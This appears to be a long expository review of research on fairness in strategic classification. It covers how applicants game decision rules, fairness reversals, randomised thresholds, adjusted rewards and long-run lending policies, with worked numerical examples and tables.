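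Before the law requires employers to give both groups the job at the same rate, they accept members of A with unclear test results but reject members of B with unclear results. In A, 72% invest in becoming qualified and 78% get the job, compared with 63% and 44% in B. If B makes up less than about 5.6% of workers, the cheapest way for employers to equalise the job rates is to leave A's standard alone and accept some members of B who failed the test. At first, they have to accept 24% of those who failed. But people who might get the job after failing have less reason to invest, so B's qualification rate drops to 54%, and employers have to accept more who failed. The process settles with 28% of B qualified and 61% of its failures accepted. Both groups then get the job at the same rate, but the gap in qualification rates has grown from 9 points to 44. A qualification rate of 72% in both groups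 would also satisfy the law, but that equilibrium is unstable.

A milder law can widen a gap in investment that comes from unequal costs. Suppose investing costs group B more than group A, and both groups face standards so low that stricter ones would make more people invest. A law that brings their hiring rates closer together lowers B's standard and raises A's, so fewer members of B invest and more members of A do. Coate and Loury therefore expect rewarding workers directly for getting better jobs to be more reliable than pressing employers to hire them.

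In the laboratory experiments reported in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the outcome in which the difference disappears, but had less success with the patronising outcome. Where the model predicted patronising, participants invested more than they should have. Carlin and colleagues attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to sure outcomes.

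Coate and Loury also assume that test results reflect qualification in the same way in both groups. If groups instead show their qualifications through different features, neither equal standards nor equal acceptance rates guarantee equal incentives. In the example with true thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, a published threshold of 0.4 gives the two groups almost equal acceptance rates but leaves A far less qualified than B.

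### Why a fair classifier can become less fair

Fairness constraints can also fail when people only game. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, compare an ordinary classifier, trained for accuracy, with a fair one trained to maximise

(1 − α) × accuracy − α × gap,

where the gap is the difference between groups in acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and α is the weight on fairness. Neither classifier anticipates gaming. The fair classifier has the smaller gap on unaltered data, but once people game, its gap can become the larger of the two. Estornell and colleagues call this a fairness reversal.

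Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 60 in group A and on 50 in group B, and everyone above 60 is qualified. The ordinary classifier's threshold of 60 produces a gap of 34 percentage points in acceptance rates. To cut the gap to 14 percentage points, the institution can raise the threshold to 70 or lower it to 40. If the groups are the same size, raising it misclassifies 24% of applicants and lowering it misclassifies 58%, so the fair classifier uses 70.

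If everyone can gain ten points by gaming, a threshold of 70 admits the people who start above 60. The fair classifier then makes the same decisions the ordinary one made before anyone gamed, so it has the same gap.

| Points people can gain | Gap under the ordinary threshold of 60 | Gap under the fair threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 14 |
| 5 | 38 | 24 |
| 10 | 34 | 34 |
| 15 | 24 | 38 |
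| 20 | 14 | 34 |

The fair classifier reduced the gap by rejecting people just above 60, most of whom belong to A. These are also the people who can most easily get accepted again by gaming the classifier. Both groups face the same gaming costs here, so the reversal does not depend on unequal costs.

Estornell and colleagues prove that if the fair classifier accepts only some of the people the ordinary one accepts, there is always some amount of gaming that causes a reversal. This holds for classifiers with many features as well as for thresholds on one score. A fair classifier that narrows the gap by accepting more people is safe from this reversal if the gap and the error rate each have a single turning point as gaming increases. The theorem does not establish whether the amount of gaming required is realistic.

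Whether a fair classifier becomes more selective depends on who is near the ordinary threshold. If the advantaged group is overrepresented among people just above it, excluding those people narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy. This applies only to low and moderate values of α. Reversals are therefore most likely when an institution wants some fairness without giving up much accuracy, which is probably the usual case.

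Estornell and colleagues simulated gaming on five standard datasets, with four types of ordinary classifier and three methods for making them fair. Reversals, in which gaming made the fair classifier less fair than the ordinary one, were common but not universal. In one comparison, on income data, the fair classifier cut men's acceptance rate from 63% to 42% and women's from 45% to 39%, and a reversal occurred at some levels of gaming. In another, on law student data, the fair classifier raised the acceptance rate of non-white students from 35% to 51% and barely changed that of white students, from 64% to 62%. It stayed fairer than the ordinary classifier over a wide range of gaming levels.

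Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) report an exception in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, an earlier version of the work. On data about reoffending, fair thresholds on single features were almost always stricter than ordinary ones, but reversals were infrequent when the classifier used all the features. The paper attributes the infrequent reversals partly to the weaker correlation between race and the most predictive features in those data. None of these experiments observed real gaming, and one dataset describes whole communities and their crime rates, so it is unclear who would be gaming the classifier.

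Both classifiers in the comparison also ignore gaming. When people can gain ten points, the fair threshold of 70 classifies everyone correctly, while the ordinary threshold of 60 wrongly accepts 34% of applicants. An institution that anticipated gaming would have published a threshold of 70 for accuracy alone, and would have to raise it to 80 to reduce the gap to 14 points. An auditor who finds that a fair classifier accepts fewer people than an ordinary one should therefore recompute the fair classifier's gap under plausible amounts of gaming.

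### Constraining what people pay and who bears the errors

Institutions can also design the fairness constraint to account for how people respond to the classifier. Keswani and Celis prove in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* that a classifier with equal acceptance rates can still leave a disadvantaged group with higher gaming costs. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80 in group A and from 20 to 80 in group B. Thresholds of 60 for A and 50 for B accept half of each group, but rejected members are on average 10 points short in A and 15 points short in B. If each point costs the same to gain in both groups, reaching the threshold would cost B's rejected members 50% more on average.

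Their method maximises accuracy while limiting this difference in cost, and it can also limit the difference in acceptance rates. It uses bounds that link each group's gaming cost to its acceptance rate, its cost function and the distance of rejected people from the threshold. The bounds cover single scores and linear classifiers with linear or quadratic costs. On American credit scores and census income data, the method gave the minority group lower costs than standard fair classifiers did.

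Keswani and Celis defend making gaming easier for a group as a way for people to correct unfair decisions, even though gaming makes scores less informative. They describe two people with the same income and debts who each receive $1,200. One uses it all to pay off a credit card, while the other pays off $600 and saves the rest. The first ends up with a higher credit score, although both are about equally likely to repay a loan. This defence is strongest if the rejected people who game are mostly qualified, which an institution would have to check.

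Diana and colleagues constrain errors instead of costs, by minimising the error rate of the worst-off group (minimax fairness). In the example where gaming costs 4 per unit of score in group A and 10 in group B, this gives a threshold of 0.675, which wrongly accepts 7.5% of group A and wrongly rejects 7.5% of group B. If A makes up 80% of applicants, this threshold halves B's error rate compared with the most accurate threshold, 0.75, but raises the overall error rate from 3% to 7.5%.

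When costs are not separable, Diana and colleagues' algorithms need a routine that finds the most accurate rule when people game it. The number of calls to this routine grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, or with its square if the institution also wants the lowest overall error among minimax-fair rules. Diana and colleagues had no such routine for their experiments, so they shifted the best ordinary linear classifier. Their method still did better for the worst-off group than classifiers that ignored gaming.

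### Constraints that encourage or discourage gaming

A constraint also changes how many people game. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, by Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, considers gaming that imitates qualified people, as when a student pays someone else to sit an exam. Only unqualified people have a reason to do this. It raises their chance of acceptance from the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR), so their expected gain is *w* × (TPR − FPR). In Liu and colleagues' model, this is also the expected gain from qualifying. A rule that distinguishes qualified from unqualified people well therefore rewards both investment and this kind of gaming.

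The table applies the model to two groups of equal size, with 70% of A and 20% of B qualified. Scores are distributed as in the two-outcome example, the reward is 1, and gaming costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The institution can use a separate threshold for each group.

| Institution | Constraint | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Unqualified members of A who game | Unqualified members of B who game |
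|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | None | 0.58 | 1.69 | 64% | 58% |
| Ignores gaming | Equal TPR | 1.10 | 1.10 | 68% | 68% |
| Ignores gaming | Equal acceptance rates | 1.76 | 0.51 | 56% | 63% |
| Anticipates gaming | None | −0.15 | 3.17 | 42% | 12% |
| Anticipates gaming | Equal TPR | 2.22 | 2.22 | 40% | 40% |

People gain most from gaming when the threshold is 1, halfway between the typical scores of qualified and unqualified people. An institution that anticipates gaming moves its thresholds away from that point. Zhang and colleagues prove that the institution becomes stricter towards a group whose members are mostly unqualified and more lenient towards one whose members are mostly qualified. This reduces gaming but can make the rule much less fair. In the example, the true positive rate rises from 92% to 98% in group A and falls from 62% to 12% in group B.

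Requiring equal true positive rates removes that gap, leaving both groups at 41%, but more than triples gaming in B. If an institution ignores gaming, requiring equal acceptance rates discourages gaming in A and encourages it in B. Zhang and colleagues also show that if both groups are mostly unqualified, anticipating gaming can narrow the gap or reverse which group is behind.

The same constraints have different effects if people can only invest, as in the original two-outcome example. Equal true positive rates would bring both groups to a qualification rate of 70%. Equal acceptance rates would make the groups swap places every round, because the expected gain from qualifying would rise above 0.60 in the less qualified group and fall below 0.60 in the more qualified group. An auditor cannot predict a constraint's effects without knowing how people can respond.

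Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model applicants who can either game the classifier or genuinely improve. Improvement costs more but tends to raise scores further. Suppose gaming adds 10 points at a cost of 0.2 and improvement adds 20 points at a cost of 0.5. An applicant who starts at 50 will game if the threshold is 58. If the threshold is 65, she will improve, because gaming would only raise her score to 60.

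A strict threshold can thus lead people to improve rather than game the classifier, and a constraint that lowers the threshold for a disadvantaged group can lead its members back to gaming. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that this can happen even if both groups have the same costs and differ only in their past qualification rates or scores. An institution that anticipates these responses can meet the same constraint and keep the incentive to improve. They tested this on artificial data built from American credit-score statistics. In the simple example, though, some applicants who start below 45 can reach a threshold of 58 by improving but cannot reach 65. The total effect depends on how many people start at each level.

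### How randomness can help

A fixed threshold makes gaming attractive because one extra point can decide the outcome. If the threshold is uncertain, each point improves a person's chances only a little. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies this idea. According to a summary by Diana and colleagues, noisier information can sometimes make an institution's decisions both more accurate and fairer to groups.

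The example with gaming costs of 4 and 10 shows how this is possible. Suppose the university announces that, once people have applied, it will pick its threshold uniformly at random between 0.37 and 0.63. Increasing a score by 0.01 then raises the chance of acceptance by less than 0.04, but costs 0.04 in A and 0.10 in B. Nobody in either group games, so the difference in costs no longer matters.

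| Rule | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.675 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.60 or 0.75 at random, announced before people respond | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.60 or 0.75 at random, drawn after people respond | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63, drawn after people respond | 6.5% | 6.5% |

With the wide draw, nobody spends anything on gaming, and if the groups are the same size, the draw is more accurate here than any fixed threshold. But if A makes up 80% of applicants, the fixed threshold of 0.75 is more accurate, so a university that cared only about accuracy would not randomise. If the university chooses between only two thresholds and keeps the draw secret, people can still aim for one of them, and members of B do worse because each point costs them more.

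Diana and colleagues also use random classifiers, but have the institution draw one and reveal it before people respond. A group's expected error is then the average of its errors under each possible classifier, which makes the best mixture much easier to compute. The expected error would not equal this average if people responded to the odds, as B's 12.5% in the table shows. Revealing the draw also removes the deterrent effect of uncertainty.

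### Treating similar people similarly

Randomness can also help people close to a cut-off. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) starts from the principle that people with similar features should have similar chances of acceptance and similar expected costs. Formally, the difference between two people's chances, or between their expected costs, must be at most a constant *M* times the distance between their features.

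Every useful fixed threshold violates this condition. Suppose applicants can raise their scores by up to ten points through gaming, and the published threshold is 70. An applicant who starts at 60 can just reach the threshold and is admitted, at a cost equal to the whole value of admission. An applicant who starts at 59.9 cannot reach it, so they don't try and are rejected. Because this jump occurs over an arbitrarily small difference in starting scores, no value of *M* is large enough.

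Suppose the university draws the threshold at random from 65 to 75, with every value equally likely, and announces it before applicants prepare. Someone who starts at 60 has a 50% chance of being able to reach it, and someone who starts at 59 has a 40% chance. Zuo and Khalili prove that the principle holds if the threshold is not too likely to fall in any small interval. They find the most accurate distribution that meets this limit by dividing the range into intervals and solving a linear programme, a standard and fast calculation. They report that the method improved the trade-off between fairness and accuracy on real data.

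In this example, the random threshold makes the university misjudge, on average, a quarter of the people who start within five points of the true threshold of 60. A fixed threshold of 70 would misjudge none of them. Zuo and Khalili's guarantee also covers only applicants' chances before the university draws the threshold. Once the university announces a threshold of 68, an applicant who starts at 58 can get in, but one who starts at 57.9 cannot.

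### Objections to deciding by chance

An applicant rejected by lottery may feel that the institution treated her arbitrarily, and a court might agree. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and losing a random draw may not count as one. An employer whose rule has unequal effects could also struggle to show that a random draw is job-related. Whether such rules are lawful probably depends on the decision and the details of the draw, and can't be determined from any of the theorems.

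One reply is that fixed thresholds are also arbitrary near the cut-off. If a score cannot reliably distinguish an applicant at 60 from one at 59, giving them similar chances reflects the evidence better than accepting one and rejecting the other. Institutions already use lotteries when they have more suitable applicants than places, as charter schools do in the United States. This reply works best if the institution limits the draw to a narrow range of scores and accepts everyone who is clearly qualified.

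The institution can also draw a single threshold at random for everyone and publish it in advance. Each applicant then faces an ordinary rule and can learn why she was rejected. This addresses the legal worry but weakens the deterrent, because people can game a published threshold. If the institution instead draws a separate threshold for each applicant, a rejected applicant could keep reapplying until she got a lenient one, unless the institution kept her original draw.

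Drawing thresholds the same way for all groups avoids the legal problems of separate rules. Zuo and Khalili's extension to group fairness does not avoid them, because it equalises acceptance rates by giving each group its own distribution of thresholds.

### Whether people can see the constraint

An institution that adopts a fairness constraint also has to decide whether to disclose it. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that both options are harmful, because advantaged people can exploit a public constraint and cause a fairness reversal, while a secret one leads people to adapt to the wrong criteria. Lv and colleagues prove that in their model secrecy lowers the expected number of qualified people accepted and raises gaming costs for both groups.

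One proposal is to publish a list of possible constraints, such as equal acceptance rates, equal error rates and no constraint at all, without revealing which one applies. People start with equal confidence in each possibility, choose how to change their features, and update their beliefs when they see the decision. In experiments on real and artificial data, this approach produced smaller gaps between groups and accepted more qualified people than either full disclosure or secrecy.

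Hiding the constraint may not prevent the reversals that Estornell and colleagues describe. People in their model respond to the classifier's decisions and do not need to know why the institution chose it. If people know the threshold is 70, a secret constraint would produce the same gaps as a public one. Lv and colleagues also prove that people's beliefs converge to the true constraint, so any benefit of hiding it should fade as they learn. This learning takes repeated decisions, so the model may fit a hiring platform that people use every week but not a university or mortgage lender to which most people apply only once or twice.

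## Changing the stakes and planning over several rounds

An institution can also change the stakes of its decision, which are the difference between what a person gets if the institution accepts her and what she gets if it rejects her. For example, a university can offer admitted students larger scholarships, and a lender can lower the interest rate on approved loans. In the investment model, the stakes are the reward *w*, which was the same for every group in the examples so far. The institution can instead keep the stakes fixed and choose its rule based on the effects the rule will have over many rounds.

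### Two fairness criteria that conflict

Error-rate balance requires a rule to have the same true positive rate in every group, and the same false positive rate. Predictive parity requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in every group, so that acceptance is equally good evidence of qualification. If a share π of a group is qualified, the odds that an accepted member is qualified are

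π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR.

When error rates are balanced, TPR/FPR is the same in every group, so these odds are equal only if π is also the same. Groups with different qualification rates can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the rule accepts no unqualified people.

The researchers who proved this conflict in 2016 and 2017 treated qualification rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty let people choose whether to qualify. The institution can then satisfy both criteria by first equalising the error rates and then adjusting the stakes until the groups are equally qualified.

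### Equalising error rates, then adjusting the stakes

Suppose an employer's test passes 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in group A, but 80% and 20% in group B. The employer cannot improve the test for B, so it adds randomness to its decisions about A. If it accepts A's members with probability *b* when they pass and *a* when they fail, the error rates match when

0.9*b* + 0.1*a* = 0.8 and 0.1*b* + 0.9*a* = 0.2.

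The solution is to accept 87.5% of the members of A who pass and 12.5% of those who fail.

Both groups now have the same expected gain from qualifying, 0.6 times the reward. Suppose the reward is 1, and the costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 1.5 in B. Then 60% of A and 40% of B qualify. If the employer raises B's reward to 1.5, the expected gain in B rises to 0.9, and 60% of B qualifies too.

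| Stage | Reward in A and B | Qualification rate in A and B | Share of accepted people who are qualified in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1 and 1 | 80% and 40% | 97% and 73% |
| Equal error rates | 1 and 1 | 60% and 40% | 86% and 73% |
| Equal error rates, adjusted stakes | 1 and 1.5 | 60% and 60% | 86% and 86% |

The first step lowers A's qualification rate by 20 percentage points, because random decisions weaken the incentive to qualify. Rewards of 1.33 in A and 2 in B would bring both groups' qualification rates to 80%, but the employer would still wrongly reject a fifth of the qualified people in each group. Penn and Patty present their construction as a proof that both criteria can hold, not as a recommendation. Their own version is even noisier, with a false positive rate of one half.

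The last row of the table also shows a different kind of unequal treatment, since an accepted member of B receives 1.5 and an accepted member of A receives 1. Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income. But those depend on income, and a larger reward based on race or sex would run into the legal limits on group-specific treatment.

A subsidy for investment could have the same effect for less money. If the employer pays for the larger reward, it spends an extra 0.5 on each of the 56% of B whom it accepts, or 0.28 per member of the group. Paying a third of B's costs of qualifying would also bring B to 60%, for 0.09 per member. But the employer would have to see what people spend on qualifying, and Penn and Patty point out that costs may be impossible to observe or impractical to change.

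### When equal stakes are enough

Once error rates are equal, offering both groups the same reward gives them the same expected gain from qualifying. The groups become equally qualified if the same share of each has costs below that gain. In the example, fewer members of B than of A can qualify at any given cost, so the same reward makes the groups equally qualified only if it leads everyone or nobody to qualify.

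Suppose instead that B's costs are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so B has fewer people than A with very low or very high costs. A common reward of 1 gives an expected gain of 0.6, and 60% of each group qualifies. A different reward can make the rates unequal. At 0.75, 45% of A and 30% of B qualify, and at 1.2, 72% of A and 84% of B qualify.

Penn and Patty add that the cost at which the shares match must not be negative. A person with a negative cost would comply without any reward, like a taxpayer who would be honest even if nobody checked. In one of their examples, 50% of one group and 84% of the other would comply unprompted. A common non-zero stake equalises the groups only by punishing compliance, which lowers both rates to 16%. This outcome satisfies error-rate balance and predictive parity, which is a good reason not to rely on those two criteria alone.

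### What can go wrong with adjusted stakes

The institution needs to know how scores are distributed among qualified and unqualified people in each group, which is hard to learn when it never sees outcomes for the people it rejects. It also needs to know how costs are distributed in each group. If B's costs in the original example ran up to 2 instead of 1.5, a reward of 1.5 would lead only 45% of B to become qualified. The error rates would stay equal, because they depend only on the rule and the scores, but 77% of accepted members of B would be qualified, compared with 86% in A.

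Gaming would do more damage, because raising B's reward by 50% also makes it 50% more attractive to imitate a qualified person. If more unqualified members of B then pass the test, the error rates are no longer equal either. The method also cannot help with facts that people can no longer change, such as a past conviction.

### Steering the population

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, also resolve the conflict by making groups equally qualified, but they keep the reward the same for everyone. In their model, an employer chooses a hiring policy that leads workers in both groups to become equally productive.

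This fails if the employer can set only a hiring threshold. Suppose an interview reflects productivity in the same way in both groups. Equal error rates then require the same threshold for both, and a shared threshold gives no extra help to a group that starts with fewer skills or pays more for training. Somerstep and colleagues prove that no threshold policy can equalise both productivity and error rates in this setting. Their proof covers groups that differ in starting skills or in training costs, but not in both.

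An employer that assesses several skills has more ways to equalize outcomes between the groups. In their second model, workers improve a skill by the weight the employer gives it, divided by a cost factor. If the factor is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, weights of 0.5 for A and 1 for B lead both groups to improve by 0.5. The heavier weight also changes who gets hired in B. The employer can offset this by adjusting its weights on skills that workers cannot change, since those affect hiring but not training. With enough skills of both kinds, some set of weights equalizes productivity, hiring rates and error rates across the groups and also achieves predictive parity.

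Somerstep and colleagues suggest that technology employers could use this approach to equalise the representation of men and women while treating both fairly. "Fairly" here refers to the resulting rates. The employer still applies different weights to men and women, so the legal objection to separate rules remains.

Somerstep and colleagues search for the best policy under which groups have equal shares of people who are productive, people who are hired, and people who are both. In a simulated labour market, the policy they found came close to meeting these constraints on new workers. The search requires a correct model of how workers respond and a reliable way to find the best policy under that model. If B's cost factor were really 3, its members would improve by 0.33 instead of 0.5, and the fairness criteria would conflict again.

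### Whether group differences can shrink

Penn and Patty assume that differences in costs, and in how well scores reflect qualification, will not go away on their own. They contrast this with Somerstep and colleagues' approach, which they describe as relying on the population to change until the differences disappear.

The disagreement affects how long an institution has to treat the groups differently. If B's costs never change and an employer cut B's reward from 1.5 back to 1, the qualification rate of B's next cohort would return to 40%. If costs fall once more of B is qualified, perhaps because children learn from qualified parents, the employer could withdraw the extra reward after a generation.

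Somerstep and colleagues' theorems do not settle this in favour of steering. Their model, too, keeps training costs fixed and lets only skills change, so the theorems do not show that the employer could ever stop using different weights. To settle it, we would need evidence on whether a group's costs fall after its qualification rate rises, but both papers are theoretical on this point.

### Accepting a loss now for a better population later

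An institution that picks the most profitable rule for each round can hurt itself as well as the people it judges. In the two-outcome example, a group stays at a qualification rate of 20% because a threshold of 1.69 is the most profitable one at that rate. If the institution publishes a threshold of 1.10 instead, its profit per applicant drops from 0.09 to 0.05 in the first round. The expected gain from qualifying rises to 0.68, so 70% of the next cohort qualifies, and profit per applicant reaches 0.53 even if the threshold stays at 1.10. Planning one round ahead is therefore enough to justify the initial drop in profit.

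Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, plan much further ahead by looking for a single policy that the institution can leave in place and that eventually produces a fair population. In their lending example, a borrower has one of four credit-score levels. Her chances of moving to another level depend on whether she gets a loan and whether she repays it.

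Under a fixed policy, these movements form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If people can eventually get from any level to any other, and the process does not repeat in a regular cycle, the population settles into the same distribution of scores wherever it starts. Rateike and colleagues search for the most profitable policy whose final population meets a fairness target, such as true positive rates within one percentage point of each other.

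They tested this in simulations that started from American credit scores. A lender that retrained every round under a fairness constraint met it by lending to everyone. The long-run policy reached the same level of fairness and earned only slightly less than a lender that ignored fairness. However, the simulations assumed that repaying a loan tends to raise a borrower's score while defaulting leaves it unchanged, which is more lenient than real credit scoring. The simulations also ran for 200 rounds. If a round lasts a year, few borrowers would live until the final round, so unfairness in earlier rounds matters a great deal.

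### One-off help under a fixed policy

In Rateike and colleagues' model, a one-off subsidy that raises people's scores cannot change where the population ends up. It changes only the path there, and in one simulation it made that path longer and less fair. Advice that helps rejected applicants improve does change where the population ends up, because it alters their chances of moving between levels. In another simulation, such advice raised the acceptance rate among people likely to repay from about 81% to about 94%.

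Under a fixed policy with fixed chances of moving between levels, the effect of a subsidy does not last. In the two-outcome example, a single round of subsidy lifted a group permanently because the institution retrains. A better-qualified cohort leads it to publish a threshold that rewards the next cohort for investing.

The lender also has to know those chances. Rateike and colleagues used simulations based on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,278 American defendants, to measure the effect of having to estimate the chances. The target was again a gap of at most one percentage point.

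| What the policymaker knows | Final benefit per decision | Final gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.049 | 0.9 points |
| Estimates from past data | 0.049 | 7.0 points |
| Estimates from trial and error | 0.043 | 8.0 points |
| Estimates from past data, updated over ten rounds | 0.049 | 1.0 point |

Estimation errors barely reduced the policymaker's benefit but made the gap almost eight times as large. An institution that monitored only its own returns would not notice the larger gap. Updating the estimates fixed the problem in the simulation, but real outcomes take a long time to observe. The dataset records reoffending over two years, and a loan can run for thirty years.

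The method also does not model incentives. Scores change because of decisions and repayments, and borrowers do not plan ahead to meet the rule. If they did, a new policy could change the chances of moving between levels, which would make estimates from the old policy wrong.

### Equal gains in qualification

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, compare how much each group improves over the whole process. Their basic target is an equal average gain, which does not close an existing gap. If group A starts at 60 and group B at 50, and both gain 10, A is still ahead by 10. They therefore also offer a version that counts the starting gap, so B has to gain more than A.

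They trace unequal gains to their causes by comparing the lender with an imaginary one that refuses everybody. Suppose scores rise by 12 points in A and 5 in B over ten years, but would have risen by 4 and 2 without any loans. Then two of the seven points of difference would have arisen anyway, and the other five come from the lender's policy. Some of those five come from the immediate effects of loans on scores. The rest come from delayed effects, because earlier loans moved people to scores from which they improve faster or slower.

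Lear and Zhang train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries decisions in a simulator and adjusts to the results. They penalise the policy for unequal gains. An optional second penalty applies when people who would benefit equally from a loan have different chances of getting one because of their group. They estimated the simulated borrowers' repayment probabilities from two loan datasets, Home Credit and Lending Club. The trained policies produced more equal gains than three other learning methods, with fairly competitive profits, although the second penalty tended to lower profits. Training reduced the immediate effects more than the delayed ones.

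The result depends on how the lender measures a gain. Lear and Zhang take the difference between the cubes of the new and old scores, because they consider progress harder at the top. On this scale, moving from 8 to 9 counts more than eleven times as much as moving from 2 to 3. If B's members mostly have low scores, they have to raise their scores by many more points than A's members for their gains to count as equal.

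The lender also needs to know how each group's scores would change without loans. Suppose B's scores are rising because of a strong local economy, but the lender attributes the rise to its loans. It will then overestimate the benefit of further loans to B, and the gap may reopen when the economy weakens.

### The price of fairness over one round and over many

Long-run planning is easier to defend to an institution if fairness eventually costs it little. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that a fairness constraint can take away in any case the model allows. Their constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the institution has made its decisions.

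In a single round, the share of profit lost can approach 100% as the limit on the gap tightens, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose they differ only in that 1% of A would reliably repay a loan, while lending to anyone else loses money and lowers scores. Lending to that 1% raises A's average and widens the gap. If the limit allows no increase in the gap, a lender that avoids harmful loans has to turn those people away and makes no profit.

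Over many rounds, the lender can instead invest in people whose scores are likely to rise. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and raises the borrower's score by 10, while a default loses 4 and lowers it by 10. Lending is profitable on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, but it raises the borrower's expected score if that chance is above 50%. If a borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, the lender loses 0.5 on average, while her score rises by an average of 4 points. If she keeps improving, lending to her becomes profitable.

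Scores in the model have a maximum, so people from every group whose scores tend to rise eventually gather there. Jabbari and Wang prove that under their assumptions this shrinks the gap between groups and brings the price of fairness close to zero. The lender applies the same investment rule to everyone, which avoids the legal problem of separate rules. But the lender never lends to people whose scores would probably fall, so the method doesn't help them, and the fairness limit has to be loose enough to allow the gap between groups that remains as a result.

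The proof relies on strong assumptions. In one version, everybody the lender invests in must be very unlikely to default. With scores up to 100 and a 5-point advantage for A among potential borrowers, the allowed default rate could be around 0.5%. A loan that safe loses money on average only if a default costs about 200 times what a repaid loan earns, so few real borrowers would need the kind of investment the theorem describes. The other version allows riskier borrowers, but the lender must observe many loans to each person before her score changes.

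Simulations suggest that the result may hold more widely. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million borrowers over 100 rounds, with repayment chances that broke one of the assumptions. A lender using the investment rule reduced the gap between the groups and earned more total profit than one that maximised profit each round and two that met a fairness constraint every round.

To use the rule, a lender must know how likely people are to repay and how repayment changes their scores. If the borrower thought to have a 70% chance of repaying really has a 40% chance, the lender loses 2 on the loan, and the borrower's score, which the loan was meant to raise, falls by 2 points on average. The lender must also be able to afford the early losses. The model leaves out the possibility that borrowers who improve will switch to a competitor.

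### When this year's rule changes next year's gaming costs

The methods above treat people's costs, or the way their scores change, as fixed over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, by Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, considers a university whose admission rule this year affects how much it costs next year's applicants to game the rule. For example, when American colleges stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

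The university in this model knows this year's costs but only a range for next year's, and that range depends on the rule it publishes now. It chooses the rule that minimises this year's loss plus next year's loss under the worst costs in the range. Next year, it sees the actual costs and chooses a new rule.

The researchers simulated 10,000 applicants using statistics on SAT scores and extracurricular activities. They compared this far-sighted university with one that ignores its effect on future costs. The table shows averages per 100 applicants.

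| | Far-sighted, year 1 | Short-sighted, year 1 | Far-sighted, year 2 | Short-sighted, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 26.8 | 25.9 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who game | 23.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Unqualified applicants who game | 13.4 | 24.6 | 2.3 | 16.5 |

The far-sighted university makes slightly more errors than the other in the first year, but less than a third as many in the second. Both universities know the actual costs in the second year, so the far-sighted one does better because it made gaming more expensive. But more than twice as many qualified applicants game in the first year under its rule. The accuracy figures do not include this burden on the first cohort, and later cohorts get most of the benefit.

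The university has to describe how its rule affects future costs, using expert judgement or past data, and the guarantee fails if the true costs fall outside the range it considers. The experiment drew its second-year costs from the assumed range, so it did not test what happens when that range is wrong. It is also uncertain whether giving a feature more weight makes it cheaper or more expensive to game. In the experiment, more weight can make a feature cheaper to game the next year, but the history of test preparation suggests the opposite, since prices fell when colleges gave tests less weight. A university that got the direction wrong could make gaming cheaper while trying to make it more expensive.

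The method lets the university limit the weights as a fairness constraint. For example, it could cap the weight on extracurricular activities if applicants start spending heavily on them. Such a cap can curb competitive spending, but it does not guarantee equal acceptance rates or equal burdens. The admissions experiment gave all applicants the same costs, so its results do not show how the far-sighted rule affects different groups.

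In the earlier example, gaming costs were 4 in A and 10 in B, and the groups' perfect thresholds were 0.75 and 0.60. If a change in the rule doubled both costs, the thresholds would fall to 0.625 and 0.55. A university using A's perfect threshold would then wrongly reject 7.5% of B instead of 15%. If only B's cost doubled, it would wrongly reject 20%. An auditor who wants to know whether raising gaming costs will help the disadvantaged group therefore has to find out whose costs will rise.
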